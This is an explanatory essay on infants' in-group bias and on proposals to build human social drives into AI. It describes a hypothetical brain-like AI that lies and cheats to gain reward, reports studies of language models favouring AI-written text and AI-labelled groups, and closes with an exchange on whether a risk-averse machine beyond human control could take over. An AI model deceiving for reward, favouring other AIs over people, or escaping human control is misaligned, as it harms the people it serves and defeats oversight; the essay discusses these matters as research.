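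A follow-up asked 87 children aged five to eight directly about blame. Of 22 children whose parents had American accents, 16 thought the Chinese-accented character had made the American-accented one cry. This is the follow-up's clearest result, but chance would produce a split that uneven about 5% of the time. The researchers asked four questions about two kinds of show and divided the children by their parents' accents, so one such result among so many comparisons is unsurprising. Children's answers about hugs and high fives showed no consistent effect of accent. The study gives researchers a hypothesis to test, but it is weak evidence that infants expect outsiders to do harm.

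### Can infants form groups without hostility?

A designer might want a machine to understand human groups without becoming hostile to any of them. Liberman, Woodward and Kinzler, in *The Origins of Social Categorization* (2017), argue that this understanding and hostility are separable in people. They define a social category as a group that lets us predict things about its members, such as what they eat or whom they befriend.

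Liberman and colleagues argue that people can have preferences and social categories independently of each other. Infants look longer at symmetrical faces, but few researchers would conclude that they have a concept of attractive people. Their preference for native speakers may likewise reflect only familiarity. People can also use categories without preferring either group, for example when they predict which language an Italian or a Japanese person speaks. Liberman and colleagues propose that preferences and categories develop in parallel and need not combine into prejudice, although in many people they eventually do.

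The food experiment supports the second half, because infants made predictions about Spanish speakers that required no feelings about them. The harm study fits the first half in an unexpected way. Infants turned against whoever was kind to the rabbit, but nothing in the study shows that they saw the rabbit as a member of a group, so infants can apparently show what looks like hostility without thinking about groups.

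However, these results come from infants of different ages who took different tests. To show that expectations and feelings are separate, researchers would need to measure both in the same infants and find that one doesn't predict the other. Pun and colleagues' results show that liking can appear without clear dislike, but not whether infants who form stronger categories are more likely to dislike outsiders.

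Liberman and colleagues cite some evidence from older children. Statements about a whole group, such as "boys like X", make children more likely to think that its members share a deep nature. Yet children who heard such statements about an invented group did not at first like its members less than children who heard statements about individuals did. This supports the idea that children can categorize people without disliking them. They may still come to dislike a group later, after they have decided which group they belong to or adults have taught them that the difference matters.

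## Newborns and infants raised differently: is the bias inborn or learned?

By nine months, a baby has heard its family's language every day and seen the same few faces thousands of times, so any preference it shows may be learned. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, uses "innate" to mean unlearned and looks for three kinds of evidence: the trait should appear before infants have had much chance to learn it, it should appear in people who grow up in very different conditions, and natural selection should plausibly have favoured it. A preference at nine months is weak evidence of the first kind and no evidence of the second.

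Newborns have had only days to learn, so they are a better test of whether the bias is inborn. To test whether it is learned, researchers can compare infants of the same age who have grown up in different surroundings. Neither test is conclusive. Newborns prefer the sound of their native language, but they heard it in the womb, so even a preference present at birth can be learned. Unlearned traits can also appear months after birth, as teeth do.

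### Which faces infants look at

In *Three-month-olds, but not newborns, prefer own-race faces*, Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2005) showed pairs of photographs to 64 white newborns in Sheffield, aged 16 hours to five days. For 48 of them, one face was white and the other was African, Middle Eastern or Asian. These newborns spent 49.73% of their looking time on the white face. The researchers then showed the same photographs to 64 white three-month-olds, whose mothers said they had had little or no contact with people of other races. These infants spent 58.80% of their looking time on the white face.

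The three-month-olds preferred the white face about as strongly when the other face was Asian (57.84%) as when it was African (60.33%). The Asian and white photographs were almost equally bright, so the infants were probably responding to facial features, not just to skin lightness.

The newborns might have shown no preference because they could not tell the faces apart. Kelly and colleagues think this is unlikely because newborns can distinguish one white face from another. The researchers conclude that infants learn the preference in their first three months. But infants' brains and eyesight also mature during that time, and all of these infants lived among white people, so the experiment cannot separate learning from maturation.

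In *Nature and Nurture in Own-Race Face Processing* (2006), Bar-Haim, Ziv and colleagues tested whether the bias is inborn or learned by comparing three groups of three-month-olds: white infants living among white people, African infants living among Africans, and Ethiopian infants born in Israel and living mainly among white people. The first two groups looked longer at faces of their own race, while the third looked equally at Black and white faces. An inborn preference for people who look like oneself should have appeared in both African groups, so Bar-Haim and colleagues attribute the preference to the faces infants see.

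The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke offered two interpretations of this result in Edge's *The Baby Lab* (2006). Babies may become wary of other groups only if they grow up without meeting them. Or they may have an instinct to favour people who look like their parents, which contact with other people can cancel out. The Ethiopian-Israeli infants had seen people of both races since birth, so their behaviour fits either interpretation. In both, what infants see affects which faces they prefer.

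Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that three-month-olds prefer female faces if their main caregiver is a woman, and male faces if it is a man. This preference seems to depend on the caregiver's sex, so explaining it doesn't require assuming that infants prefer people like themselves.

Experience also affects which faces infants can tell apart. According to a review, *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing*, infants gradually lose the ability to distinguish faces of other races, and by nine months they can distinguish only faces of their own race. At three months, infants who fail to distinguish other-race faces after seeing one example succeed after seeing several. Infants who keep seeing monkey faces between six and nine months remain able to tell monkeys apart. Own-race faces may therefore attract attention simply because infants have become skilled at processing them.

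The looking preference isn't stable either. *Modeling Infant i's Look on Trial t* followed infants over time and found no reliable overall preference at three months, but at six and nine months they looked longer at the other-race face. Even at three months, which face an infant preferred depended on the infant's style of looking. If longer looks showed loyalty to one's own race, that loyalty would have to reverse within a few months.

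### When race begins to affect choices

In the Kinzler and Spelke experiment described earlier, white ten-month-olds accepted toys about equally from a Black woman and a white woman, although infants of that age had favoured native speakers in the same kind of test. Their paper also reports two experiments with older children, using the same two women. In one, 24 white children aged about two and a half had two presents each to give. On average they gave 1.00 to the white woman and 0.96 to the Black woman. Their first presents were divided just as evenly, 11 to 12, so the even split doesn't seem to come only from children giving one to each woman to be fair.

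Ten of 12 white children aged five or six said they would rather be friends with the white woman. When asked whom babies would choose to take toys from, 11 of the 12 picked the white woman, though the babies had shown no such preference.

The researchers conclude that social preferences based on race emerge between the ages of two and a half and five, perhaps because children grow up in societies where race often marks group membership. The timing is approximate because the oldest group was small and answered questions instead of giving presents. But the giving game could detect a preference at two and a half, since it had shown one for native speakers at that age. A preference for looking at own-race faces at three months evidently need not lead to favouritism for years, if it ever does.

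Kinzler and Spelke suggest that language may affect choices earlier than race does because infants start hearing language before birth. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation, which requires only learning, and with the evolutionary explanation for children's attention to accent, which requires an inborn tendency to give some differences more weight than others.

### Growing up with more than one language

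Infants who are around more varied people seem to draw less rigid boundaries between groups. In *Probing the impact of exposure to diversity on infants' early social categorization*, Immel and Liberman (2024) tested 96 infants aged about 8 to 14 months using the food experiment described in the previous section. When infants in this experiment look longer at two actors who disagree about a food, it suggests that they expected the actors to share tastes.

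Parents reported how much of each language their infant heard from family, carers and other people. When the actors spoke different languages, infants who heard more of a second language looked relatively longer when the actors disagreed about food, as though they expected speakers of different languages to agree. A relationship that strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. When both actors spoke English, the infants' exposure to a second language made no reliable difference.

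The researchers also used census figures to estimate the share of households in each infant's area that spoke a language other than English. This share ranged from 19% to 44% and did not predict infants' expectations. Living near speakers of other languages may have little effect on an infant who rarely spends time with them.

The study measured expectations, so it doesn't show that these infants liked foreign speakers more. It was also observational, and although the researchers accounted for income, families who mix with speakers of several languages may differ in other ways. When the researchers simply divided the infants into monolinguals and bilinguals, they found no difference between the groups, so they did not reproduce the earlier result. They suggest this was because too few infants fitted neatly into either category.

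Evidence about liking comes from older children. In *Monolingual and bilingual children's social preferences for monolingual and bilingual speakers*, Byers-Heinlein, Behrend and colleagues (2016) asked children aged four to six which of two adults they would prefer as a friend. In Arkansas, 18 English-speaking children chose between an adult who spoke only English and one who spoke English and Spanish, and they chose the English-only speaker 60% of the time. In Montreal, where most residents speak both French and English, 22 monolingual children also preferred monolingual speakers. There, 20 bilingual children showed no preference as a group, though some preferred monolingual speakers and others bilingual ones.

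Byers-Heinlein and colleagues argue that the Arkansas children were partly avoiding outsiders, because both adults spoke the children's language and the bilingual adult differed only in also speaking another. A simpler possibility is that the children preferred the adult they could understand better. The English speaker said each sentence twice in English, while the bilingual speaker said it once in English and once in Spanish, so the children could understand only half of what the bilingual speaker said.

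The Montreal results resemble those for infants in mixed neighbourhoods. The monolingual children heard the city's other language about 10% of the time on average, yet still preferred speakers of their own language. But another study cited in the same paper found that 19-month-olds in more linguistically diverse neighbourhoods were more willing to imitate a foreign speaker. Perhaps children need less contact with other languages to imitate a foreign speaker than to want one as a friend.

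Varied experience doesn't necessarily make children more accepting of people they have never encountered. Byers-Heinlein and two colleagues had earlier found that both monolingual and bilingual children preferred a native accent to an unfamiliar Haitian one. Brazilian children who knew several regional accents favoured their own over an unfamiliar Portuguese accent, and did so more strongly than children who knew only one. Contact may therefore widen the range of people a child treats as familiar without weakening the preference for familiar people.

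### What five-day-olds look at

While the studies of faces and languages are about whom infants favour, the most striking recent newborn study, *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025), is about kindness. The researchers showed babies about five days old two looping animations side by side, each with two identical grey balls. In the first experiment, one animation showed a ball approaching the other ball, and the other animation showed it backing away. The second experiment used a version of the hill show, and the third repeated those films with new babies.

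| Films | Looking at the friendly film | Looking at the unfriendly film | Newborns who looked longer at the friendly film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching or avoiding | 44.5 seconds | 25.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| Helping or hindering | 45.6 seconds | 30.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| Helping or hindering, repeated | 45.2 seconds | 28.2 seconds | 14 of 18 |

If newborns looked at random, 42 or more out of 54 would favour the same kind of film in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments. In the first two experiments, other newborns saw control films in which one ball never moved by itself, so the films showed no helping or avoiding. Only 8 of 18 newborns in the first experiment and 6 of 18 in the second looked longer at the film with the matching movement. A liking for upward movement therefore cannot explain the results for helping.

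Learning is also an unlikely explanation. The newborns had hardly had time to see anyone helped up a slope, and people who approach a newborn may cuddle it or prick its heel. Geraci and colleagues reasonably conclude that something unlearned directs newborns' attention, but what it responds to is less certain. In the helping film both balls move uphill, while in the hindering film one pushes against the other as it climbs. Newborns could therefore be drawn to matching movements without valuing help, and the researchers leave open whether the preference is moral or merely social.

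The newborn study was also limited to white babies of Italian parents from one hospital. The researchers had planned to repeat the control films too, but the lead author changed universities and lost access to newborns. Looking longer at help is different from choosing a helper, which infants months older did not reliably do in the 37-laboratory study. Hamlin, who helped lead the newborn study, said in UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts* that the study "doesn't settle that debate" about whether morality is learned or innate.

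Nothing in the films was more like the newborn than anything else, so the study provides no evidence about whether newborns prefer those like themselves or favour their own group. Nobody has yet found such a bias in newborns. They have shown an apparently unlearned interest in friendly behaviour and no preference for faces of their own race. This doesn't prove that kindness is inborn and bias is learned, because an inborn bias might not appear until infants have had months of experience to learn whom to favour.

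### Three accounts of where the bias comes from

On one account, people are born biased against those who differ from them. Wynn and colleagues come close to this position. They describe children's altruism as "selective from the start" and think babies actively dislike those with different views, as the section on puppets explained. But they accept that favouring one's group begins with a simple preference for the familiar, and that culture and reasoning can overcome early biases.

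In a more elaborate version, Carruthers argues that our ancestors lived in tribes that were often at war, so natural selection gave people a specialised system for learning who belongs to which group. In his account, infants use cues such as language, clothing and joint activity to identify their own group, which they favour by default. They start out indifferent to other groups, but people's indifference can quickly turn to hostility when another group seems to be a threat or competitor. He reasons that infants have had little chance to learn about groups, so their expectations of loyalty within groups are probably innate. But by their first birthday, infants have watched relatives, carers and strangers treat one another differently, which may teach them more than he allows.

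On a second account, only a liking for familiar people is inborn, and infants learn from experience who is familiar. This liking can produce an in-group without any inborn attitude to outsiders. Familiarity can also develop quickly. Wynn and colleagues describe a study in which children later helped an adult about twice as much if the adult had played a simple back-and-forth game with them rather than just greeted them in a friendly way.

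According to the third account, infants have no inborn rule about people and learn to prefer certain people by the same general processes they use to learn about everything else. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* takes this view of the helper studies, arguing that infants may just link a character with a striking event, such as bouncing.

The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Infants who regularly meet two groups | Two new puppets, one of which shares the infant's taste | Familiar people and familiar objects |
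|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn leaning against those who differ | Still cooler towards the group less like themselves, unless experience overrides the leaning | Favour the similar puppet and dislike the other | Differences between people matter most |
| Inborn rule of liking familiar people | Like both groups | No preference | The preference applies to people |
| General learning alone | Like whichever group experience has made attractive | No preference, unless infants have learned that agreement is pleasant | Similar preferences for both |

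Kelly and colleagues' newborn result is evidence against an inborn preference for a particular kind of face. It doesn't favor one account over another, because none of them requires newborns to prefer their own race. The results from Ethiopian-Israeli infants and bilingual children fit the second and third accounts most easily. The Vancouver finding that infants liked familiar speakers without clearly disliking foreign ones fits those two most easily too, although Carruthers also expects indifference when there is no threat.

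The puppet studies are the best evidence for an inborn bias against those who are different, because the similar and dissimilar puppets were equally unfamiliar. But a small replication of the taste study found no preference, and the harm study has no direct replication. Even if both results are sound, the infants were at least several months old and might have learned that people who agree with them are pleasant to be around.

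Choosing between the other two accounts is harder. In the 2007 language study, familiar speech made infants look longer at a face but not at a moving shape, which suggests that the preference is specific to people. In the toy tests, white infants did not favour the white woman even though they knew white faces well, so familiarity isn't always enough to produce a preference. A rule about familiar people would therefore have to give more weight to some features, such as language, than to others.

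However, general learning can produce something that looks very much like a group preference. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, built eight artificial fish, each controlled by a neural network that learned from what the fish saw. Four orange fish grew up together in one virtual tank and four blue fish in another. Nobody programmed them to like other fish. Their only reward came from curiosity:

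reward = difference between what the network predicted it would see next and what it then saw

After training the fish, the researchers switched off learning and placed each one between an orange group and a blue group. On average the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour. When all eight shared a tank, they stayed closer to fish of their own colour. The experiment imitated one with real zebrafish, which also preferred the colour they had grown up with, whatever their own colour.

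This shows that a learner can come to favour its own group without an inborn social drive, but not that infants do so. The artificial fish had never seen the other colour during training, so they may have learned to approach orange shapes, for example, and learned no response to blue ones. An infant who has met few foreigners might behave similarly, but infants have many more sources of reward than curiosity.

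A rule of liking familiar people fits the infant evidence best, though general learning remains a serious alternative. The case for an inborn bias against outsiders depends heavily on the harm study.

### Copying a rule whose result depends on experience

If the second account is right, the inborn part of human bias is a rule for forming an in-group from early experience, and it doesn't specify any particular group. A designer who copied this rule into a machine could search the program for prejudice and find none. The machine would acquire its in-group only when it began to meet people or learn from records of them, so two machines with the same program could end up favouring different communities.

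The designer would therefore have to control the machine's early experience as well as its program. The language studies suggest that regular interaction with several groups matters more than living near them. A few examples of a minority language in a large body of training data might have little effect, just as a mixed neighbourhood seems to have little effect on an infant who rarely meets the neighbours. Even a machine with broad experience might favour familiar groups over unfamiliar ones, as the bilingual children did when they heard a Haitian accent.

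Equal exposure may not produce equally strong preferences either. McGraw and colleagues' fish had the same design and the same kind of upbringing, and differed only in their random starting connections and in what each happened to do. Five spent more than 90% of their time with the familiar group, while the other three spent between 55% and 63%. A designer would have to test each trained machine, because they couldn't tell from the rule or the training data how strong its preference had become.

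The other two accounts would call for different precautions. If people have an inborn leaning against those who differ from them, a machine that copied this leaning might need an explicit correction, since varied company alone might not remove it. If general learning is enough to produce the bias, leaving out human social drives would not guarantee impartiality, since the artificial fish had no such drives and still separated by colour.

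## Proposals to build human social drives into AI, and how far the warning applies

Several researchers think that the human brain could show programmers how to make an AI care about people. Their proposals don't seem to take the infant experiments on bias into account, and no critic seems to have cited those experiments against them. The warning is therefore an inference from infant psychology to AI design. How much it should worry designers depends on which parts of human psychology they would copy, and the proposals differ on this.

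### Byrnes's four social drives

Byrnes has developed the most detailed proposal. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that programmers have discovered how the human brain produces intelligence and have built a machine that learns the same way. The machine is powerful but, in his words, a "ruthless sociopath AI". It lies and cheats to increase its reward and is indifferent to what happens to people. The programmers then ask him what reward function they should write instead. He would start by looking at people, because some turn out compassionate and honest, and he thinks their inborn drives are part of the reason.

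In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes that a single circuit deep in the brain produces both compassion and spite. Suppose that Ann notices how Ben is feeling. The circuit treats Ben as either a friend or an enemy, and its effect also depends on whether Ben is thinking about Ann. This gives four drives:

| | Ben is not thinking about Ann | Ben is thinking about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ben is a friend | Sympathy: Ann feels good when Ben is happy and bad when he suffers | Approval: Ann feels good when Ben thinks well of her |
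| Ben is an enemy | Schadenfreude: Ann feels good when Ben suffers and bad when he is happy | Provocation: Ann wants to pick a fight with Ben |

The judgement of friend or enemy reverses Ann's response to the same observation. A formula for the left-hand column, which simplifies what Byrnes describes in words, is

reward = s × m × h

where h is how happy Ben seems to Ann (negative if he is suffering), m is how much he matters to her at that moment, and s is +1 if he is a friend and −1 if he is an enemy. If h is −5 and m is 1, Ann's reward is −5 when Ben is a friend and +5 when he is an enemy. Byrnes thinks that m depends on how much physical arousal Ann feels when she notices Ben, which roughly reflects how important he seems to her.

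Ann also has to learn who her friends are. Byrnes suggests that people learn from everyday experience to welcome anyone who shows sympathy for them or for those they care about, and to be wary of anyone who does not. An infant who judges a dog puppet by how it treats a rabbit may be doing something similar.

A machine that had only sympathy, and so cared only about how people feel, might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval prevents this in people, because it develops into pride, a self-image and respect for other people's wishes. He would therefore build in both drives and look for a balance in which sympathy has some effect without overriding everything else, though he doesn't yet know where that balance lies.

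He would leave out schadenfreude and provocation. "We should not be slavishly copying human social instincts", he writes, and gives two reasons. People develop their social behaviour in human bodies and cultures, and at human speed, so the same drives might lead a machine to behave differently. Some human instincts, such as bloodlust and status-seeking, are also undesirable in themselves.

In a footnote, Byrnes suggests that designers could easily remove the two hostile drives by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting, s, at +1. He isn't worried that such a machine would fail to stand up to bullies, since it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims. But he is less sure that designers can leave out a major emotion without side effects. In his account, people's sympathy depends partly on briefly simulating what others feel, and a machine incapable of spite might simulate those feelings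 badly. It might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, unless programmers can find another way to compensate.

### Training signals, caregiving and mammalian emotions

In an essay for Asterisk magazine, the researcher Adam Marblestone builds on Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part starts out knowing very little. The steering part, which is mostly fixed at birth, sends it rewards and other signals that determine what it learns.

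The steering part can't contain ideas such as "colleague" or "important scientist", yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict when the steering part will react, and that these predictions connect inborn reactions to ideas people acquire later. Laughter may work this way. Tickling combines a hint of danger with basic safety and makes babies laugh, and they gradually learn to laugh at more abstract situations with the same combination.

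Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". He cites mouse experiments that identified circuits for loneliness and mating in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that belongs to the steering part. These experiments support the idea that inborn circuits shape social behaviour, but they don't test whether any such circuit sorts people into friends and enemies. Byrnes calls his 2026 preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a sketch.

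Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to learn how the brain teaches itself to be friendly. He would then use similar methods in AI, rather than copy the brain exactly. This wouldn't require designers to install any particular human bias, but a similar teaching method could still reproduce infants' bias if that bias comes from an inborn rule of liking familiar people.

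He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not help people steer a superintelligence. He thinks Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if large language models, which learn mainly from text, can become generally intelligent.

Marblestone mentions the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's hope that AI could have something like a maternal instinct, which allows a baby to influence a much more capable adult. In Hinton's comparison, the machine is the mother. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, is more interested in people as the carers. Parents already raise independent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them, and she thinks AI researchers could learn from how they do it. She points out that a father looking after a helpless infant expects nothing in return,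 because he has come to treat the infant's interests as his own.

The infant experiments have little direct bearing on this idea, because they tested whom infants approach, while Gopnik is writing about how adults care for dependents. However, parental care is also partial, since most parents do far more for their own children than for anyone else's. Gopnik acknowledges that care often grows out of particular relationships, and she notes that many religious traditions regard extending it from family to people in general as moral progress. A machine with only a maternal instinct might protect the people it had adopted even when doing so harmed others. To avoid this, designers would also have to reproduce whatever leads some people to care about strangers.

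An older proposal mostly concerns what a machine should believe about people. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't realise that the family loves it. They argue that a machine learning human values would make fewer such mistakes, and need fewer examples, if it started with better assumptions, based on seven emotional systems that neuroscientists have proposed as common to all mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The machine would then refine its assumptions by observing people.

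That list includes rage as well as care, but this is only a problem if the machine acquires the emotions itself. A robot that expects people to get angry will understand them better than one that doesn't. Sarma and Hay aren't entirely clear about whether the machine should have these emotions or only expect them in people. They describe the mammalian systems as "implicit priors" on the values that the machine has to learn, but they also imagine an AI built around a "core mammalian goal structure". The first is an assumption about people, but the second sounds more like a reward function, and a machine with rage in its reward function could be dangerous however well it understood people.

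Sarma and Hay also hope that a very capable machine could settle many conflicts by finding the values behind people's demands. In their example, one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second wants noodles, both may be happy with Thai. Group loyalty is harder to satisfy this way. If two groups each want their own members to come first, no option will give both what they want, however well the machine understands their values. Even a value learner with no bias of its own could therefore have to decide how much weight to give people's biases.

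A 2022 proposal was closer to Byrnes's. Many plans for safe AI depend on a person to check what the machine does, so they assume that something in the human brain makes people fit for this job. The proposal was to identify the brain processes responsible for kind and moral behaviour and build an improved version of them into AI. Designers might include the processes behind altruism, for example, and omit those behind envy.

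### Can a designer keep kindness and leave out the bias?

A designer who copied all human social drives would also copy any inborn bias. The warning fully applies to such a plan, but none of these researchers clearly advocates one. Byrnes wants to select from human drives, Marblestone wants to imitate how the brain teaches itself, and Sarma and Hay want a starting point that the machine will revise. Infant bias is an argument against selective copying only if kindness and bias are hard to separate.

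In a comment on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, one reader suspects that whatever produces the friendly drives will probably produce the hostile ones too, and that more capable systems will increasingly resist attempts to separate the two. This is a general intuition about complex systems, and the reader offers no experiment to support it.

The 2022 proposal raised a more specific difficulty, that a capacity to love one's neighbour may bring a capacity to hate the neighbour's killer. The suggested remedy was to also copy people's ability to criticise their own motives. This might help, but people have always had that ability, and it hasn't stopped them from hating their enemies.

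Even a machine with no inborn hostility could acquire something like it. Suppose a machine cares about Ben, and Ben often competes with Carl for the same jobs. Whenever Carl fails, Ben is happy and the machine gets a reward, so it may come to want Carl to fail. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that a learned desire lasts only if it continues to predict reward. The machine should therefore lose this desire if Ben and Carl stop competing. Until then, any sympathy it has for Carl would work against the desire, but might not outweigh its concern for Ben.

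Byrnes gives some reasons to think the inborn drives, at least, are separable. He suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus control responses to friends and to enemies, even if they work in similar ways. Sympathy and approval, by contrast, come from the same circuits in his account, so it should be harder to have one without the other. He also thinks people's personalities differ partly because their drives differ in strength. If so, a designer might be able to weaken one drive without losing the rest. But these are hypotheses about the brain, and even if they are wrong, programmers could still build the drives separately in a machine.

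The infant results provide some evidence for both sides. In the harm study, 14-month-olds switched from preferring the helper to preferring the harmer. A single friend-or-enemy setting would produce that switch, so similar machinery could underlie both friendly and hostile responses, though the infants may only have been looking for allies. But a designer could fix such a setting in one position, and the Vancouver experiments suggest that the friendly response can develop without much hostility towards strangers.

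The infant evidence slightly favours the view that designers could leave out hostility, but it can't settle the question. No experiment has removed an infant's capacity for hostility to see whether its kindness survives, and the evidence comes from humans, whose brains evolved under pressures that need not apply to a machine.

However, removing hostility would not make a machine impartial. If s is always +1, the machine never enjoys anyone's suffering, but it may still care less about some people than about others, because m can vary. If m is 1 for a neighbour and 0.1 for a foreigner, the foreigner would have to suffer ten times as much to affect the machine equally.

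Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail:

- Ann does not notice Ben at all.
- She notices him but does not really see him as a person.
- She sees him as an enemy.
- She sees him as unimportant.
- She wrongly believes that he is doing well.

Fixing the friend-or-enemy setting prevents only the third. Byrnes adds that sympathy gives people a reason to let the others happen. Seeing a friend suffer hurts, so people may look away, or persuade themselves that the friend is fine or doesn't matter. A machine that found others' suffering unpleasant could also learn to avoid evidence of it.

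This is a stronger argument for inseparability than the reader's comment, because here the neglect comes from kindness itself rather than from a separate hostile drive. Byrnes thinks wanting approval helps counteract this neglect in people, since they like to think of themselves as compassionate and to have others think so too. But the effect depends on whose approval they want, and someone who wants to impress people who despise foreigners has little reason to be kind to foreigners.

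The evidence that infants favour familiar people is stronger than the evidence that they welcome harm to others, so the infant findings also give more reason to worry about neglect than about cruelty. Designers who leave out schadenfreude and provocation would avoid cruelty, the more alarming problem, but would still face the better-supported risk of neglect.

### Whom would a machine care about?

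Philosophers use the term "moral circle" for the beings whose welfare someone takes into account. Byrnes worries that a machine's moral circle could be too small or too large. It might exclude people, leaving the machine as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria, or it might include teddy bears, leading the machine to use resources for their welfare that could have helped people.

Byrnes thinks that human brains have inborn ways of detecting other people, which respond to cues such as faces, speech, soft touch and the way people walk. These reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but people can still disagree about flies. Programmers could build similar detectors with ordinary machine-learning methods. He leans towards making them respond to people and not to animals. How well animals did would then depend on how much people wanted them to do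 well, which he thinks people generally do want when they don't have to give anything up for it.

Such a machine would be designed to treat all human beings as its in-group. It could also acquire a narrower in-group by accident if its detectors came to work better on some people than on others, as infants' skill with faces does. If programmers trained a speech detector mainly on a few languages, it might respond less reliably to people who speak others, and the machine would then have less sympathy for them. Designers could check for this by testing the detectors on many kinds of faces and voices before using them to control rewards.

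A moral circle need not have a sharp edge. The reader who doubted that friendly and hostile drives are separable also suggested that a machine's concern might fade with distance, whether geographical or ideological. One way to write this is

weight = 1 / dᵏ

where d is someone's distance from the centre of the circle and k controls how quickly concern fades. The reader suggests that k = 2 could be better than k = 4. At a distance of 10, someone would count for a hundredth as much as a person at distance 1 if k were 2, but only a ten-thousandth as much if k were 4. A machine of the second kind would technically care about everyone, yet it might put one country's security above almost anything that happened to the rest of the world.

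A machine's makers might also design it to want their own approval. Byrnes points out that programmers could choose whose approval a machine wants, whereas parents have little control over whom their teenagers admire. This would make the machine easier to guide, but if the makers chose themselves, it could also learn to share their attitudes to outsiders. Byrnes worries instead that a machine seeking approval may learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. He is therefore more hopeful about machines whose pride in being honest grows out of their own enjoyment of understanding things.

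Another possibility is that AI systems will favour one another. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. When GPT-4 wrote the AI version, the models preferred it 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. Human judges, who did not know which was which, preferred it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time. When GPT-3.5 wrote it, the models still preferred it more often than people did for products and papers, but not for films. There were only 13 human judges, so the comparison is rough. In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), a response to critics, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues allow that the models may be reacting to a style of writing rather than to who wrote it, though people who write differently would lose out either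 way. A reanalysis by Żatuchin (2026), *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general appeal would predict, which was not reliably different from zero. The analysis would very probably have detected a preference of five points. These models therefore seem to prefer AI-written prose in general, without noticeably favouring their own. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, notes that all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

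Labeling other participants as AIs appears to produce something more like group loyalty in language models. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabeled and 17.4% of the time when they were labeled as AI assistants. When they were labeled as human, the rate was 11.8%, which was not reliably different from 13.3%.

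Even meaningless labels had an effect. When the researchers assigned a model to a blue group, it followed a mistaken blue majority 16.4% of the time and a mistaken green majority 4.2% of the time. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Adopting a group's answer is also different from caring about its welfare, so these results aren't direct evidence of parochial bias. But they suggest that language models, like the artificial fish, can learn group preferences without built-in social drives, in this case from text full of human ones.

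### Starting from culture, or without social drives

Some people who work on AI safety would rather start from culture and reflection than from instinct. They point out that people have had much the same social instincts throughout history, yet for most of it few objected to slavery, even when they saw enslaved people suffer every day. Concern for distant strangers and for animals owes much to argument and writing, so a machine that learned its values from those sources might be kinder than a typical person. In this view, infants' biases are a reason to rely less on human instincts, and designers shouldn't expect to fix the problem just by choosing which ones to copy.

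But culture contains biases too. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which are trained only to predict text, favoured the in-group and disparaged out-groups. Only some of the models further trained in how to respond to people did so. Learning from human writing therefore doesn't avoid the problem, although further training may reduce it.

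Some evidence suggests that training can also widen a machine's moral circle. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used a small number of artificially written documents to make a language model more compassionate towards animals. It reports that this did not reduce the model's abilities, and that compassion for animals and for people seemed to be complementary. If that holds more generally, designers may not have to choose between the two, and Byrnes's preference for a machine that cares only about people may be unnecessarily narrow. However, unlike that model, the machine Byrnes has in mind learns continuously from rewards, and the same method might not work on it.

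Reflection can also change values in either direction. Byrnes describes a dilemma about whether to lock in some of a machine's values, such as the belief that torture is bad. Locking them in may prevent moral progress and make the machine brittle when the world changes, but otherwise designers can't predict what values it will end up with. He leans towards leaving its values open, as people's are, and relying on the machine to protect what it cares about. But such a machine could presumably learn to exclude some people as well as to include more.

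The main argument for giving a machine human-like drives is that a machine without them could be worse. Byrnes expects a brain-like machine without these drives to be indifferent to everyone. If he is right, a lack of perfect impartiality is a poor reason to reject a machine that cares about some people more than others, because the people it cares about less might still be better off than with a machine that cared about nobody.

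The same argument doesn't justify copying schadenfreude. An indifferent machine might kill people who were in its way, but it would have no reason to make them suffer as an end in itself. A machine that enjoyed its enemies' suffering would have that reason, so it could be worse for them than an indifferent one. This is a good reason to leave out the hostile drives, even if that makes the machine's sympathy somewhat less reliable.

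Another reader of Byrnes's 2026 post argues that a machine doesn't have to care about people as long as it is strongly averse to risk. It would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so people could buy its cooperation cheaply. Byrnes replies that people can make attractive offers only while they control what the machine can get. Once it can act freely, it could take what it wants at little risk, so its caution would no longer restrain it. The reader responds that a machine in that position could pay itself and would still have no reason to gamble on a takeover. If Byrnes is right, risk aversion can't replace concern for people in a machine they no longer control, and designers would still need to decide how widely that concern should extend.

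## A mathematical model of when a biased starting point corrects itself

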